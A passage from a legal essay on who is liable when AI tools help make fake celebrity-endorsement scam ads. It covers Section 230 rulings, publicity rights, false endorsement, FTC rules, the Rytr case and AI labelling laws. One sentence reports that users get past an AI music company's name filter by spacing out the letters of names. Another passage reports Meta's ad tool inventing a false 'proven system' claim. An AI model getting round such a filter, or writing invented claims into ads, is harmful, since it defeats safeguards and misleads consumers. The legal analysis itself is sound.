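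In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited Section 230's intellectual property exception to federal law, which excludes publicity rights because they come from state law. Judge Seeborg followed this in *Suddeth*. He also rejected the advisers' false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, because a decision after *CCBill* confines the exception to established rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. A celebrity whose name is a registered trademark might have a stronger claim than an adviser with only a good reputation.

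The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, disagrees. A Facebook ad for a dating service used a photograph of Karen Hepp, a television newsreader in Philadelphia, without her permission. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) the court held, by two votes to one, that her claim under state publicity law fell within the exception.

The wording favours the Third Circuit, because the exception refers to "any law", while neighbouring parts of Section 230 specify federal or state law where Congress wanted to distinguish them. The Ninth Circuit argues that states define these rights differently, so a website serving the whole country would have to follow the strictest state's law, which would "fatally undermine" the immunity. That concern is real, but under the Third Circuit's reading, Section 230 still bars most state claims, including defamation and negligence.

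Whether Section 230 blocks Duarte's claim could therefore depend on where she sues. Meta's terms send most American users' disputes to courts in California, where the Ninth Circuit's narrower reading applies. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. Even in Philadelphia, Duarte would have to prove that Meta itself violated her right of publicity.

### When the platform's AI writes the ad

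When Reuters tested Meta's ad review, the Advantage+ feature offered Jeff Horwitz ten AI-made variants of his get-rich-quick ad with new pictures, including invented people of different ethnicities. One promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta suggested that he approve all ten so that its software could test them and spend his money on the most successful. The software had already written the variants, and if he had agreed, it would also have chosen which of them most people saw.

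The judge in *Bouck* relied on this episode, but described Horwitz as telling the tool what kind of ad he wanted. In Horwitz's own account, he uploaded an ad and the system offered alternatives. His version makes Meta's contribution look larger, because he didn't ask for the new claims. The judge wrote that the new text was "still the creation of Meta", even though a scammer had inspired it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces the passage.

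Meta can argue that the tool only adapts ads, and that it treats a bakery's ad the same way as a scammer's. The advertiser supplies the scheme, the link and the promise of impossible returns, and decides whether to publish the variants. If a platform counted as the author of every ad its software rephrased, it would be liable for errors it could not check, such as a bakery's false claim that its bread is organic. The platform might then withdraw a tool that honest small businesses find useful.

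The argument that the platform helped create the ad is stronger when its software adds a factual claim. Horwitz's original ad did not say that he had a "proven system". The software added that claim, and it was false. Few people would say that a human copywriter who invented it had merely adapted the ad. The advertiser is also responsible because he approved the claim, but the statute allows for more than one creator.

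Whether a tool creates or adapts therefore depends on what it adds. Suppose the fraudster uploads the Duarte video and accepts all of Meta's enhancements.

| What the software does | Does it add to what makes the ad illegal? |
|---|---|
| Shows the ad to men who click on investment ads | No, under *Suddeth* |
| Crops the video and adds a download button | Probably not, though *Forrest* leaves room to argue |
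| Combines a genuine photograph of Duarte with the line "I doubled my savings", both of which he uploaded | Arguably, because the combination creates the false endorsement |
| Writes "Ana's proven system works for everyone" | Yes, under *Bouck* |
| Generates a new picture of Duarte holding the app | Probably, by the reasoning in *Bouck* |

The combination in the third row is a realistic possibility. Meta's Dynamic Creative tool mixes an advertiser's images, text and sound into personalised versions of an ad (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). The tool could produce a false statement without generating any new words.

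*Bouck* is a weak precedent. It is one trial judge's ruling on allegations, other judges are free to ignore it, and the case ended before anyone had to prove which of the 86 versions contained text written by Meta's AI. The Reuters test shows what the tool could write, but not what it wrote for those scammers. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, therefore warn platforms about the ruling only on the condition that other courts follow it.

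### Does a platform know what its software has checked?

Even without Section 230 protection, a platform is liable only if plaintiffs prove their claim. The *Bouck* investors accused Meta of aiding and abetting fraud. In California, this requires showing that Meta substantially helped the fraud and knew about that particular fraud, not just that scams are common on Facebook.

The judge decided that a jury could infer that Meta knew the ads were scams, because Meta had reviewed them and they were "facially ridiculous". Meta argued that software had done most of the reviewing. The judge found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. He also suggested that Meta could have known earlier, when a scammer asked Meta's AI for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

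Goldman objects that the judge did not properly consider when a machine can be said to "know" something. Tushnet, also a law professor, argues that the ruling punishes Meta for reviewing ads automatically instead of not reviewing them at all. She adds that if the ads were so absurd that Meta must have seen through them, the victims may struggle to show that believing them was reasonable.

The last objection is weaker than it looks, because a company that reviews millions of ads a day should recognise patterns that a retired football fan does not. But if more thorough review exposes platforms to more liability, the ruling discourages it. A passed review shows only that the software did not flag the ad, whereas a penalty bid shows that Meta suspected the advertiser. The "facially ridiculous" test would also miss a careful fake, such as a Duarte ad in which she says only that she wishes she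 had started investing sooner.

The judge also let a negligence claim proceed. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that part of the ruling, because California generally doesn't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, even between parties with no contract. Most scam victims' losses are purely financial.

### A separate company that made the fake

The Duarte fraudster used one company's video generator and another's voice-cloning service, so he did not need Meta's AI. Neither company ran the ad, and it is unsettled whether Section 230 would protect them.

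The argument against protection is that a generator's output is not "information provided by another". Goldman reads *Bouck* as implying that Section 230 mostly does not apply to new material a model produces, as opposed to material it repeats word for word. On that reading, the video company is more exposed to liability than Meta was, because it made the whole clip and not just a variant. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, but the Court decided the case without ruling on the point.

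The companies could answer that the customer supplied everything that made the ad fraudulent. He provided Duarte's photographs, wrote the script and added the app's logo. They could quote *Suddeth*, where the judge said that the scammers alone chose to use the advisers' likenesses and invent their endorsements. They could also argue that a general-purpose generator is at least as neutral as a targeting system.

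The difficulty is clearest with the voice-cloning service. The fraudster typed every word, so the words are information that he provided. But the service supplied Duarte's voice, which turned his script into a false endorsement. In a stranger's voice, the script would not have persuaded anyone that she had doubled her savings. A court applying the material contribution test would probably find that Section 230 did not protect the service. The video company has a slightly better argument because its clip shows only a woman talking in a kitchen, though the company made the face that viewers recognised.

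Both companies would still have a strong defence on knowledge, because neither received a request as suspicious as the one the judge described in *Bouck*. The video company never saw the promise about savings, and a genuine sponsor might have sent the voice company a similar script. A developer that had released its model for people to run on their own computers would not have received any request.

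## The right of publicity and false endorsement claims

Even if Section 230 does not protect a company, Ana Duarte still needs a legal claim against it. American law gives her two main claims over the use of her face and voice. She can sue under the right of publicity, or for false endorsement under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, which covers ads likely to make consumers think she approves of a product. Both claims apply much more readily to the fraudster than to the companies whose software he used.

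### What she would have to prove

In California, which has some of the most developed case law, judges have created a right-of-publicity claim with four elements:

1. The defendant used the plaintiff's identity.
2. The use was to the defendant's advantage, commercial or otherwise.
3. The plaintiff did not consent.
4. The plaintiff suffered an injury as a result.

California also has a statute that protects a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. It is narrower, because it covers only defendants who knowingly used the identity on a product or to advertise or sell something. A plaintiff who wins gets at least $750, plus the defendant's profits from the use. That minimum would help the regional doctor, whose endorsement may have no market price. But the losing side pays the winner's legal fees, so a weak claim could cost her far more than $750.

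New York judges never created a right of publicity, so plaintiffs there depend on a statute. According to *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), a federal ruling on cloned voices, a plaintiff must show that someone used her name, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without her written consent. She normally has one year from first publication to sue.

States differ most on whether the right survives death and for how long. It lasts 70 years after death in California and 100 in Indiana. New York's main statute protects only the living, though a 2021 amendment added some protection for the dead. A dead actor's family may therefore have a claim over an ad in one state but not in another.

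False endorsement is the same claim nationwide, and it depends on whether consumers are likely to be confused about who sponsors or approves a product. In celebrity cases, the Ninth Circuit considers factors including how well the audience knows the person, how close the likeness is, whether anyone was actually confused and what the advertiser intended. The plaintiff need not be a celebrity, but consumers have to recognise her, because they would not infer an endorsement from an unknown face. The doctor could meet that test in her own region. Since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, the Lanham Act has applied only to uses in American commerce, so Duarte could not rely on it against an ad shown only in Spain.

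### Imitation before AI

The fraudster might argue that the voice in the ad is a computer's and not Duarte's. American courts dealt with a similar argument long before AI could clone voices.

In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Ford had permission to use the song, and nobody copied a recording. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit still held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product is unlawful in California.

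*Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) applied that rule to a Doritos radio ad sung by an imitator of Tom Waits, who refused on principle to appear in commercials. A jury awarded Waits about $2.5 million, mostly in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit upheld nearly all of it but struck out $100,000 for false endorsement, because the other damages already compensated him for the same harm. Duarte could likewise bring both claims over one ad, but would not be paid twice for the same harm.

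*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further, because the ad used neither Vanna White's face nor her voice. It showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the game show White co-hosted. The Ninth Circuit held that the robot was not a "likeness" under California's statute, but that White could sue under the judge-made right because the ad plainly referred to her. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that such a broad right would let celebrities control anything that reminds people of them.

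Under *White*, Duarte could probably sue in California over a generated footballer who merely resembled her and wore her number. According to Oetken, though, New York courts have consistently dismissed claims about fictional characters who share some of the plaintiff's traits but not a name, picture or voice.

These cases establish that imitating someone can count as using their identity, but they give less guidance on who is responsible. Midler sued Ford and its agency, not the backing singer. In Duarte's case, the fraudster is in Ford's position, and the voice-cloning service is closer to the singer's.

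### Suing the advertiser

The fraudster's conduct meets every element of a right of publicity claim. He used Duarte's face and voice to attract deposits, she never agreed, and she lost a fee and some of her supporters' trust. The false endorsement claim is almost as clear, since the ad works only if viewers are confused about whether she endorsed it.

Collecting the money is much harder. Suppose a genuine campaign with Duarte would have cost €200,000. A court could award her that sum, but first she would have to find a man who used a rented account and may live in another country. The agency that rented him the account is easier to find, but it may never have watched the video.

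A plaintiff's position is different when the advertiser is known, as in a suit against the underwear company EBY. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* reports that a content creator agreed to be a brand ambassador for EBY and alleges that the company then used AI to make a fake version of her and posted a video showing it partially nude. She does not have to trace a stranger through ad accounts, and the company has a business and a reputation to lose.

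The dispute in such a case would likely be over consent. An ambassador agrees to some commercial use of her image, so a court would have to decide whether her agreement covered generating new footage. If New York law applied, the company would need her written consent. An agreement to be photographed in its clothes would be weak evidence that she had agreed to appear undressed in scenes she never filmed.

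### Did the AI company "use" her identity?

Lovo, the company in the cloned-voice case, sells software that reads scripts aloud. Its staff hired two voice actors through a freelance marketplace, Paul Lehrman for $1,200 and Linnea Sage for $400. They told Lehrman that his recordings were for research only, and Sage that hers were test scripts for internal use. The actors allege that Lovo cloned their voices and sold them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". They found out when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast.

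In July 2025 Oetken let their New York publicity claims go ahead and rejected several defences that other AI companies may want to use. Lovo argued that New York protects only dead people from digital copies, because the 2021 amendment mentions only them. Oetken replied that New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated image of a living person could be a "portrait", and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. He also rejected Lovo's defence that it had given the voices new names, since people could still recognise the voices. He declined to dismiss the claims as too late, because the software kept producing new recordings.

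Lovo had chosen the two voices, included them in a paid product and used them in its promotional material. A company that clones whatever recording a customer uploads has done much less. The companies in Duarte's case would therefore argue that the fraudster used her identity and that they only supplied a tool.

| What the company does | Did it use her identity for its own advantage? | Closest case |
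|---|---|---|
| Trains a model on footage of her, but the model cannot reproduce her | Probably not | None decided |
| Copies her from a photo or recording that a customer uploads | Unsettled | *Doe v. X.AI*, pending |
| Produces her likeness when a customer types her name | Arguably yes | *Lowery v. Suno*, pending |
| Sells a ready-made voice that people recognise as hers | Yes, if she proves the facts | *Lehrman v. Lovo* |
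| Puts a clone of her in its own ads | Yes | *Midler* and *Lovo* |

The fraudster used uploaded photographs and a minute of recorded speech, so his case belongs in the second row. The pending case in that row is against xAI, whose chatbot Grok can edit pictures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, a woman suing as Jane Doe says an X user had Grok make a deepfake of her. Her claims include appropriation of likeness and a breach of California's publicity statute. She may have more trouble than Duarte showing commercial use, because nobody used the picture to sell anything. But if a court decided that xAI had used her identity by generating the image, the same reasoning could apply to the company that generated Duarte's face.

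### When the customer types a name

When a customer types "Ana Duarte" instead of uploading photographs of her, the likeness depends on what the model already contains, so the company has a weaker argument that everything recognisable came from the customer.

In August 2026 the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery and two others brought a class action against Suno, which makes AI-generated songs. They say that Suno built musicians' identities into its model so that users can call them up by name. Suno replies that its software replaces names with descriptions, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock" (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). The musicians answer that users can get past the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name. Suno also argues that a prompt is the user's act, not its own (The Tokyo Ticker,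 2026, *Your voice is not a genre*).

In November the musicians filed a new complaint that added 16 plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore. It relies on publicity laws in 14 states and Puerto Rico (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). Suno had argued that the original four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they neither lived nor represented a dead artist. The new complaint also alleges that Suno's latest model put Colón's name, with its accent, into the lyrics of a salsa song. If true, this is hard to reconcile with Suno's account, because a description such as "salsa with trombones" would not have contained his name.

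The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss the next day because a new complaint had replaced the one Suno was attacking. Suno can raise the same arguments again, so Houghton reads too much into the denial by seeing it as a sign that prompts containing names are becoming a serious legal risk for AI companies.

### Is training enough?

Several pending suits concern the data used to build AI models. In August 2026 Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss claims by book narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop AI, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

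Plaintiffs who rely on training alone face two obstacles. If they complain that a company copied recordings, the claim resembles a copyright claim, and federal copyright law overrides equivalent state claims. A copyright claim would not help Duarte if a broadcaster owns the match footage. If she complains that the company used her identity, she has to identify something in which people can recognise her, and training alone doesn't produce that.

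David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, avoided the copyright problem by suing over the model's output. He says the male host in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcasts, sounds like him. His complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), relies on both California's publicity statute and the judge-made right of publicity. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were really about copied recordings.

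Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court in July. He explained in the *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) that Greene's claims concerned the program's output, and that copyright doesn't cover a voice. Google had argued that *Midler* was different because a human did the mimicry, but Breyer replied that *Midler* was about imitating voices in general. He added that copyright law would override any claim by Greene that the copying itself was unfair competition.

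*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October a state judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a complaint has no valid legal claim even if its facts are true. Greene still has to prove his case. *Midler* concerned a deliberate imitation, so it would matter a great deal if Google had used an actor who happened to sound like Greene.

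Training could still matter as evidence of who supplied the likeness. If a customer enters only Duarte's name and the model produces her face, the company must have supplied the likeness.

### Whose commercial advantage?

Suppose the fraudster pays the video company €20 a month. The company earns the same amount whether he generates a video of Duarte or of his cousin, so it can argue that it gained nothing from Duarte's identity in particular. This argument is good if the company's tool is general-purpose and few people use it to copy celebrities.

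A video company's defence against a publicity claim is weaker if famous faces attract its customers. New York courts define a trade purpose as a use that would "draw trade to the firm", and Oetken thought that Lovo's tutorials could meet this definition because they made the product more appealing. A company that advertised with clips of footballers, or bought search ads for their names, would have the same difficulty. If half of its customers had signed up to copy public figures, a judge would also find it hard to believe that those figures' identities were worth nothing to the company.

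Lovo's terms warned customers against using cloned voices to imitate celebrities except for personal entertainment, but promised paying subscribers full commercial rights to everything they made. The judge let the actors' consumer-protection claim proceed because Lovo may not have had those rights to give.

### Why false endorsement fits AI companies badly

The same ruling dismissed the actors' false endorsement claim. Trademark law protects signs that show consumers a product's source or sponsor, whereas Lovo was selling the actors' voices as the product. Oetken compared the case to one in which Babe Ruth's daughters could not use trademark law to stop a publisher from printing his photographs in a baseball calendar, because the pictures showed what was in the calendar and did not suggest that Ruth had sponsored it. He also worried that actors who won on the plaintiffs' theory could sue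 newcomers who happened to sound like them, because the Lanham Act does not require intent.

Duarte's claim against the fraudster avoids that problem. Her face in his ad does suggest sponsorship, and the judge distinguished the actors' case from celebrity endorsement cases, where he thought preventing confusion had substantial benefits. But her face in a video company's output looks more like Ruth's photograph in the calendar. The company has not told its customer that she endorses anything, and the customer knows she doesn't. The ad confuses its viewers, but the company never published it. The claim would fit if the company used her likeness in its own marketing, since customers might then assume that she had a deal with it.

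### Liability for helping

If the companies did not use Duarte's identity themselves, she could still try to hold them responsible for helping the fraudster. For false endorsement, she would rely on a rule from trademark law. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is liable if it encourages an infringement, or keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit held that eBay had to know about particular listings, not just that counterfeits were sold on its site. A company that deliberately avoids finding out can still count as knowing.

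Under that standard, the video company is probably safe from liability at first, while the voice company, which had the script, is more exposed. Both positions would change if Duarte's agent sent the companies the ad and they could trace it to the fraudster's accounts. If they kept serving him after that, they would know they were helping a fraudster. By then, however, he would already have the finished video on his computer.

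It is unclear how far California's aiding and abetting rule, which the *Bouck* investors used against Meta, applies to the right of publicity. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold payment companies responsible for websites that used models' images without permission.

California's statute is clearer about those who publish ads. It exempts newspapers, broadcasters and other advertising media unless they knew that the use was unauthorised. If Meta counted as such a medium, a penalty bid would not be enough to prove that it knew, because Meta could suspect an advertiser of fraud without knowing that Duarte never gave permission. A message from her agent saying so would be much better evidence.

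### Free speech

The First Amendment protects most uses of a famous person's name or likeness outside ads, including in news, biography and satire. This protection can cover altered pictures. In *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001), the Ninth Circuit ruled for a magazine that had digitally dressed Dustin Hoffman in a designer gown for a fashion article, because the article was not simply an advertisement. For creative works, California courts ask whether the artist transformed the likeness or merely reproduced it. A comedian who satirises a prime minister with a fake clip of them praising toilet cleaner would have a strong defence.

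The fraudster would have no First Amendment defense, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A realistic AI-made likeness of Duarte reading his script would not count as transformative either, since he needs viewers to think it is her.

AI companies can argue more convincingly that the video generator that made the Duarte clip could also make the comedian's, and that a company facing damages for every recognisable face might block all such faces. This is a reason to hold companies liable only for what they sell, advertise or knowingly assist, rather than for every likeness their users create. *Lovo* does not show whether courts will agree, because Lovo raised no free-speech defence.

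Suno argues that typing a musician's name is like a producer asking a band for more of that musician's "vibe", and that nobody owns a style. Klein also reports Suno's objection that the musicians' theory would create a "shadow state law IP regime" overlapping with copyright. These arguments are plausible for music, where a name can be shorthand for a kind of guitar sound. They would be much weaker for Duarte, because someone who types her name into a video generator almost certainly wants her face.

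### Japan

Japan has no publicity statute, but its Supreme Court recognised publicity rights in names and portraits in 2012. The Tokyo District Court extended them to voices on 30 September 2026, according to *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026). Anime voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued over a TikTok account with more than 200,000 subscribers, which he said had used an AI clone of his voice to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and paranormal phenomena.

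The defence argued that the voice was AI-generated and only sounded like his. The court reasoned that a voice represents a person as a portrait does, and that using it without permission can infringe publicity rights if the purpose is obviously to exploit its commercial appeal. The Duarte ad would easily meet that test. A voice-cloning company might not, because a court would have to decide whether it meant to exploit her voice or was selling a service that works with anyone's.

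Tsuda still lost, because he had asked for the videos to be deleted and the account had already closed. The Tokyo Ticker reports that the court therefore never decided whether anyone had infringed his own rights. Duarte would often face the same problem, because scam ads may run for only a few hours or days, and a court order to remove one would usually come long after it had gone.

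## Advertising rules on endorsements, impersonation and AI labels

Duarte can sue only if she can find a defendant, but a regulator can act without her. In the United States that is mainly the FTC, which enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. Section 5 protects consumers, so the FTC's rules depend on whether an ad misleads the people who see it, and Duarte's permission matters only as far as it affects whether they are misled.

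### The Endorsement Guides

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the agency applies section 5 to product recommendations in ads. They aren't binding law, so the FTC still has to prove that a particular ad was deceptive. An endorsement has to reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and if the ad presents her as a user of the product, she must use it. The ad must disclose any payment or other connection that viewers would not expect.

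Advertisers can be liable for false claims made through their endorsers. Endorsers can be liable for claims they know or should know are false. Intermediaries such as advertising agencies and review brokers can be liable for creating or spreading endorsements they know or should know are deceptive.

The Guides fit a fabricated endorser awkwardly because they were written for endorsers who hold an opinion. Duarte has no opinion about the trading app, said nothing for which she could be liable, and was not paid. In 2023 the FTC partly fixed this by defining an endorser as someone who is or appears to be an individual. The fraudster's ad is therefore an endorsement if viewers are likely to think the views are Duarte's, and he is responsible for the claim.

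Under the Guides, the test is still whether an endorsement is truthful, not whether the celebrity gave permission. Suppose the bank that has a contract with Duarte generates a video, with her approval, in which she says its account doubled her savings. The ad is deceptive if she never opened an account. Suppose instead that she once truthfully told an interviewer that she uses a certain broker, and the broker, without asking her, generates a clip of her repeating it. Viewers might wrongly conclude that she works with the broker, but they would learn nothing false about the product. Duarte would have a much stronger case against the broker than the FTC would.

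### The rule on fake testimonials

Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned businesses from creating or selling fake reviews and testimonials, including celebrity testimonials. A testimonial is fake if it materially misrepresents whether the person exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. A business also breaks the rule if it spreads a testimonial about its own product that it knew or should have known was fake. The FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

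The Duarte ad breaks this rule because she never used the app. Rewriting the script would not help the fraudster much, since "I only wish I had started sooner" also implies that she uses it.

The words "create" and "sell" could also cover the voice-cloning service, because it produced the recording and charged for it. The service would reply that it sold access to software, and that its customer created the testimonial by writing the script. The FTC's later treatment of the company Rytr suggests that the agency's current leadership would accept that reply.

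### The rule on impersonation

The FTC (2024) published a separate rule on impersonating governments and businesses in March 2024. It bans marketers from falsely posing as either, or misrepresenting that either sponsors or is affiliated with them, according to *FTC Highlights its Work Enforcing the (Relatively New) Impersonation Rule* from Advertising Law Updates. The FTC says it has won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect, Newsroom America reported in October 2026.

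This rule bans fake messages from Duarte's bank but generally not fake messages from Duarte herself. It also protects a business's officers, a term that includes employees and agents, so it covers some fake endorsements, likely including the ads that used Savita Subramanian, Bank of America's equity strategist. If the generated Duarte wore a jacket with her club's badge, the FTC could argue that the ad falsely implied the club's backing, though that argument would be weak.

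On the day it published the final rule, the FTC tried to close this gap by proposing to ban the impersonation of individuals as well (*Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, 2024). Duggan, writing for the consumer group Truth in Advertising, listed false celebrity endorsements first among the scams that the change would ban. In the technology industry, the software trade association SIIA and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported covering individuals, according to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2024).

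The FTC scheduled a hearing on the ban for 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. It does not appear to have issued a final rule on individuals since. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists the impersonation rule among its current rulemakings but doesn't specify a planned change.

The agency has since turned its attention to platforms. In August 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned that social media companies could face lawsuits and penalties for "burying their head in the sand" about fraudulent advertisers, as Miller (2026) reported. In September the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering updating the impersonation rule to address platforms' role. In its notice, the agency argued that platforms profit from optimising ads "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate", according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms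 Combat Fake Ads* (2026).

Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* supports such rules and quotes the FTC's view that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk" of scam ads. But the notice concerns scams that impersonate governments and businesses, so even a strict new rule might not cover the Duarte ad. The notice is also only the first step, and the existing rule took more than two years to get from that step to publication.

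### Supplying the means to deceive

The 2024 proposal also covered suppliers. Under "means and instrumentalities" liability, a company can be responsible for someone else's deception if it supplied a tool or service that it knew, or had reason to know, would be used to deceive. The FTC's standard example is a person who makes fake Internal Revenue Service badges for sale, according to the Wiley law firm's *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*. Unlike fake badges, video generators have many honest uses.

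The FTC's first draft of its impersonation rule, in 2022, included a provision on supplier liability. The agency removed it from the final rule after objections, then proposed it again with an explicit knowledge requirement. In December 2024 it decided not to proceed with that proposal "at this time".

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that supported the provision, argued that suppliers often act as gatekeepers and that scams could not reach their present scale without them. This is a good argument about a platform, which can stop an ad from reaching anyone, but it is weaker for the video company in the Duarte example, because the fraudster could use another generator.

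Opponents objected mainly to the cost of policing customers. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, urged the FTC to reconsider liability for companies whose generative AI might be misused. Szóka and Jung (2024), of the think tank TechFreedom, argued that the rule would cut short the debate over whether Section 230 protects AI tools. Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's statement that the changes would impose no compliance costs. The FTC reasoned that section 5 already prohibits supplying the means to deceive, so the rule would not make anything else illegal. That is formally true, but a company that had ignored a vague duty might well start monitoring its customers once the duty carried large penalties.

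How much monitoring a company would need depends on what it must know to be liable. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) urged the FTC to consider the effects of requiring actual knowledge or only constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known. For example, a voice-cloning service might receive 1,000 requests a month for a public figure's voice reading an investment pitch, 900 of them fraudulent. Under an actual-knowledge standard, the service would be liable only for customers it knew were fraudsters, perhaps because a victim had complained. Under a constructive standard, the FTC could argue that the 90% fraud rate gave the service reason to suspect all 1,000 requests. Refusing them all would also block the 100 legitimate ones.

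### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing service that included a tool for drafting reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of supplying the means to deceive and of an unfair practice. Rytr did not publish the reviews itself. According to the complaint, some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them, and the tool added specific details that users had not supplied.

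Rytr settled without admitting liability. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI* (2025) explains that the final order of 16 December 2024 prohibited Rytr from offering any AI service that generates reviews or testimonials. Ten days later the FTC published its decision to drop the supplier provision from the impersonation rule, so at that point the theory it had used against Rytr did not become a rule for all companies.

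The agency set the order aside after a year, by a 2–0 vote in December 2025. It was by then led by Ferguson, who had dissented from the original case. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts and the agency have accepted this kind of liability, and concludes that Rytr's conduct matched none of them. The comparison with the Duarte example in the last column is an inference from that reasoning.

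| When a supplier can be liable | Why the FTC cleared Rytr | The AI companies in the Duarte example |
|---|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself created such material | Arguable for the voice company, which produced the false recording |
| Its product is inherently deceptive | The tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the user to edit | No, because real sponsors use the same tools |
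| It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will deceive | The complaint did not connect heavy use to published fake reviews | Probably not at first, but yes if they keep serving the fraudster after seeing proof |

The FTC's best argument for withdrawing the order was that the complaint did not identify one false review that a customer had generated with Rytr and published. An agency could have an honest reason to generate hundreds of reviews, such as drafting them for real customers to edit, though that becomes harder to believe as the number grows. The ban also stopped Rytr from helping people who only wanted a first draft of a truthful review.

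Ferguson's comparison of Rytr with makers of "pencils, paper, printers" is less convincing. Software that invents a detail its user never mentioned, such as a shampoo curing a dog's itching, contributes more to the deception than a pencil does. Meta's ad tool did much the same when it added a "proven system" to a reporter's fake ad. The voice company added no words but supplied the voice that made people trust them.

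The unfairness claim failed for a similar reason. The FTC found that the complaint did not adequately show any injury. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A case about cloned celebrity voices could start from victims' actual losses, but the agency would still have to weigh them against the benefits to honest users.

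No court ruled on Rytr, though it is often treated as the main test of this theory on a generative AI provider. The company agreed to the order in 2024 and to its removal in 2025. Policy also influenced the reversal, since the White House had directed the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". A future commission with different members could bring a similar case, ideally with evidence that customers had used the tool for fraud. For now, an AI company can still be liable if it knowingly keeps serving a fraudster, but the FTC is unlikely to act against a company merely for offering a tool that fraudsters like.

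### The EU's labelling duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act splits labelling duties between providers of AI generators and the people who use them. Providers must mark output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Obviously artistic or satirical works need only a less intrusive disclosure, which would help the comedian with the toilet-cleaner video.

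The disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The marking duty began on the same date for new generators, but the EU postponed it for those already on the market, apparently until 2 December 2026. If so, older generators have had to comply for only a few days. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act defines a deepfake partly by whether the content would falsely appear authentic, and the depicted person's consent makes no difference. So the bank with a real contract must label its generated video of Duarte, just as the fraudster must. A platform has no duty under Article 50 merely because it runs the ad, but if it offers advertisers its own image generator, it must mark the generator's output.

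### New York's synthetic performers

New York's law took effect on 9 June 2026. It requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose when an ad contains a "synthetic performer", and applies to visual and audiovisual ads that reach a New York audience, wherever the advertiser is based. Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) lists penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

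The law probably does not apply to the Duarte ad. It defines a synthetic performer as one who is not recognisable as any identifiable person, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026). A fraudster must therefore label an invented pensioner who praises his app, but apparently not a perfect copy of Duarte. The distinction makes some sense, because New York's publicity statute already requires Duarte's written consent, whereas an invented pensioner has no rights to enforce. A generated footballer who resembles Duarte could fall under either law, depending on whether viewers recognise her as Duarte.

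New York's duty to disclose synthetic performers falls on a business that produces or creates an ad for its own goods or services. The duty applies even if the ad isn't misleading, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). That makes a breach easier to prove than fraud. But the law gives individuals no express right to sue, so the state's attorney general would probably enforce it, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*. New York was the only state with such a law when ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* was published, although a similar bill was pending in California.

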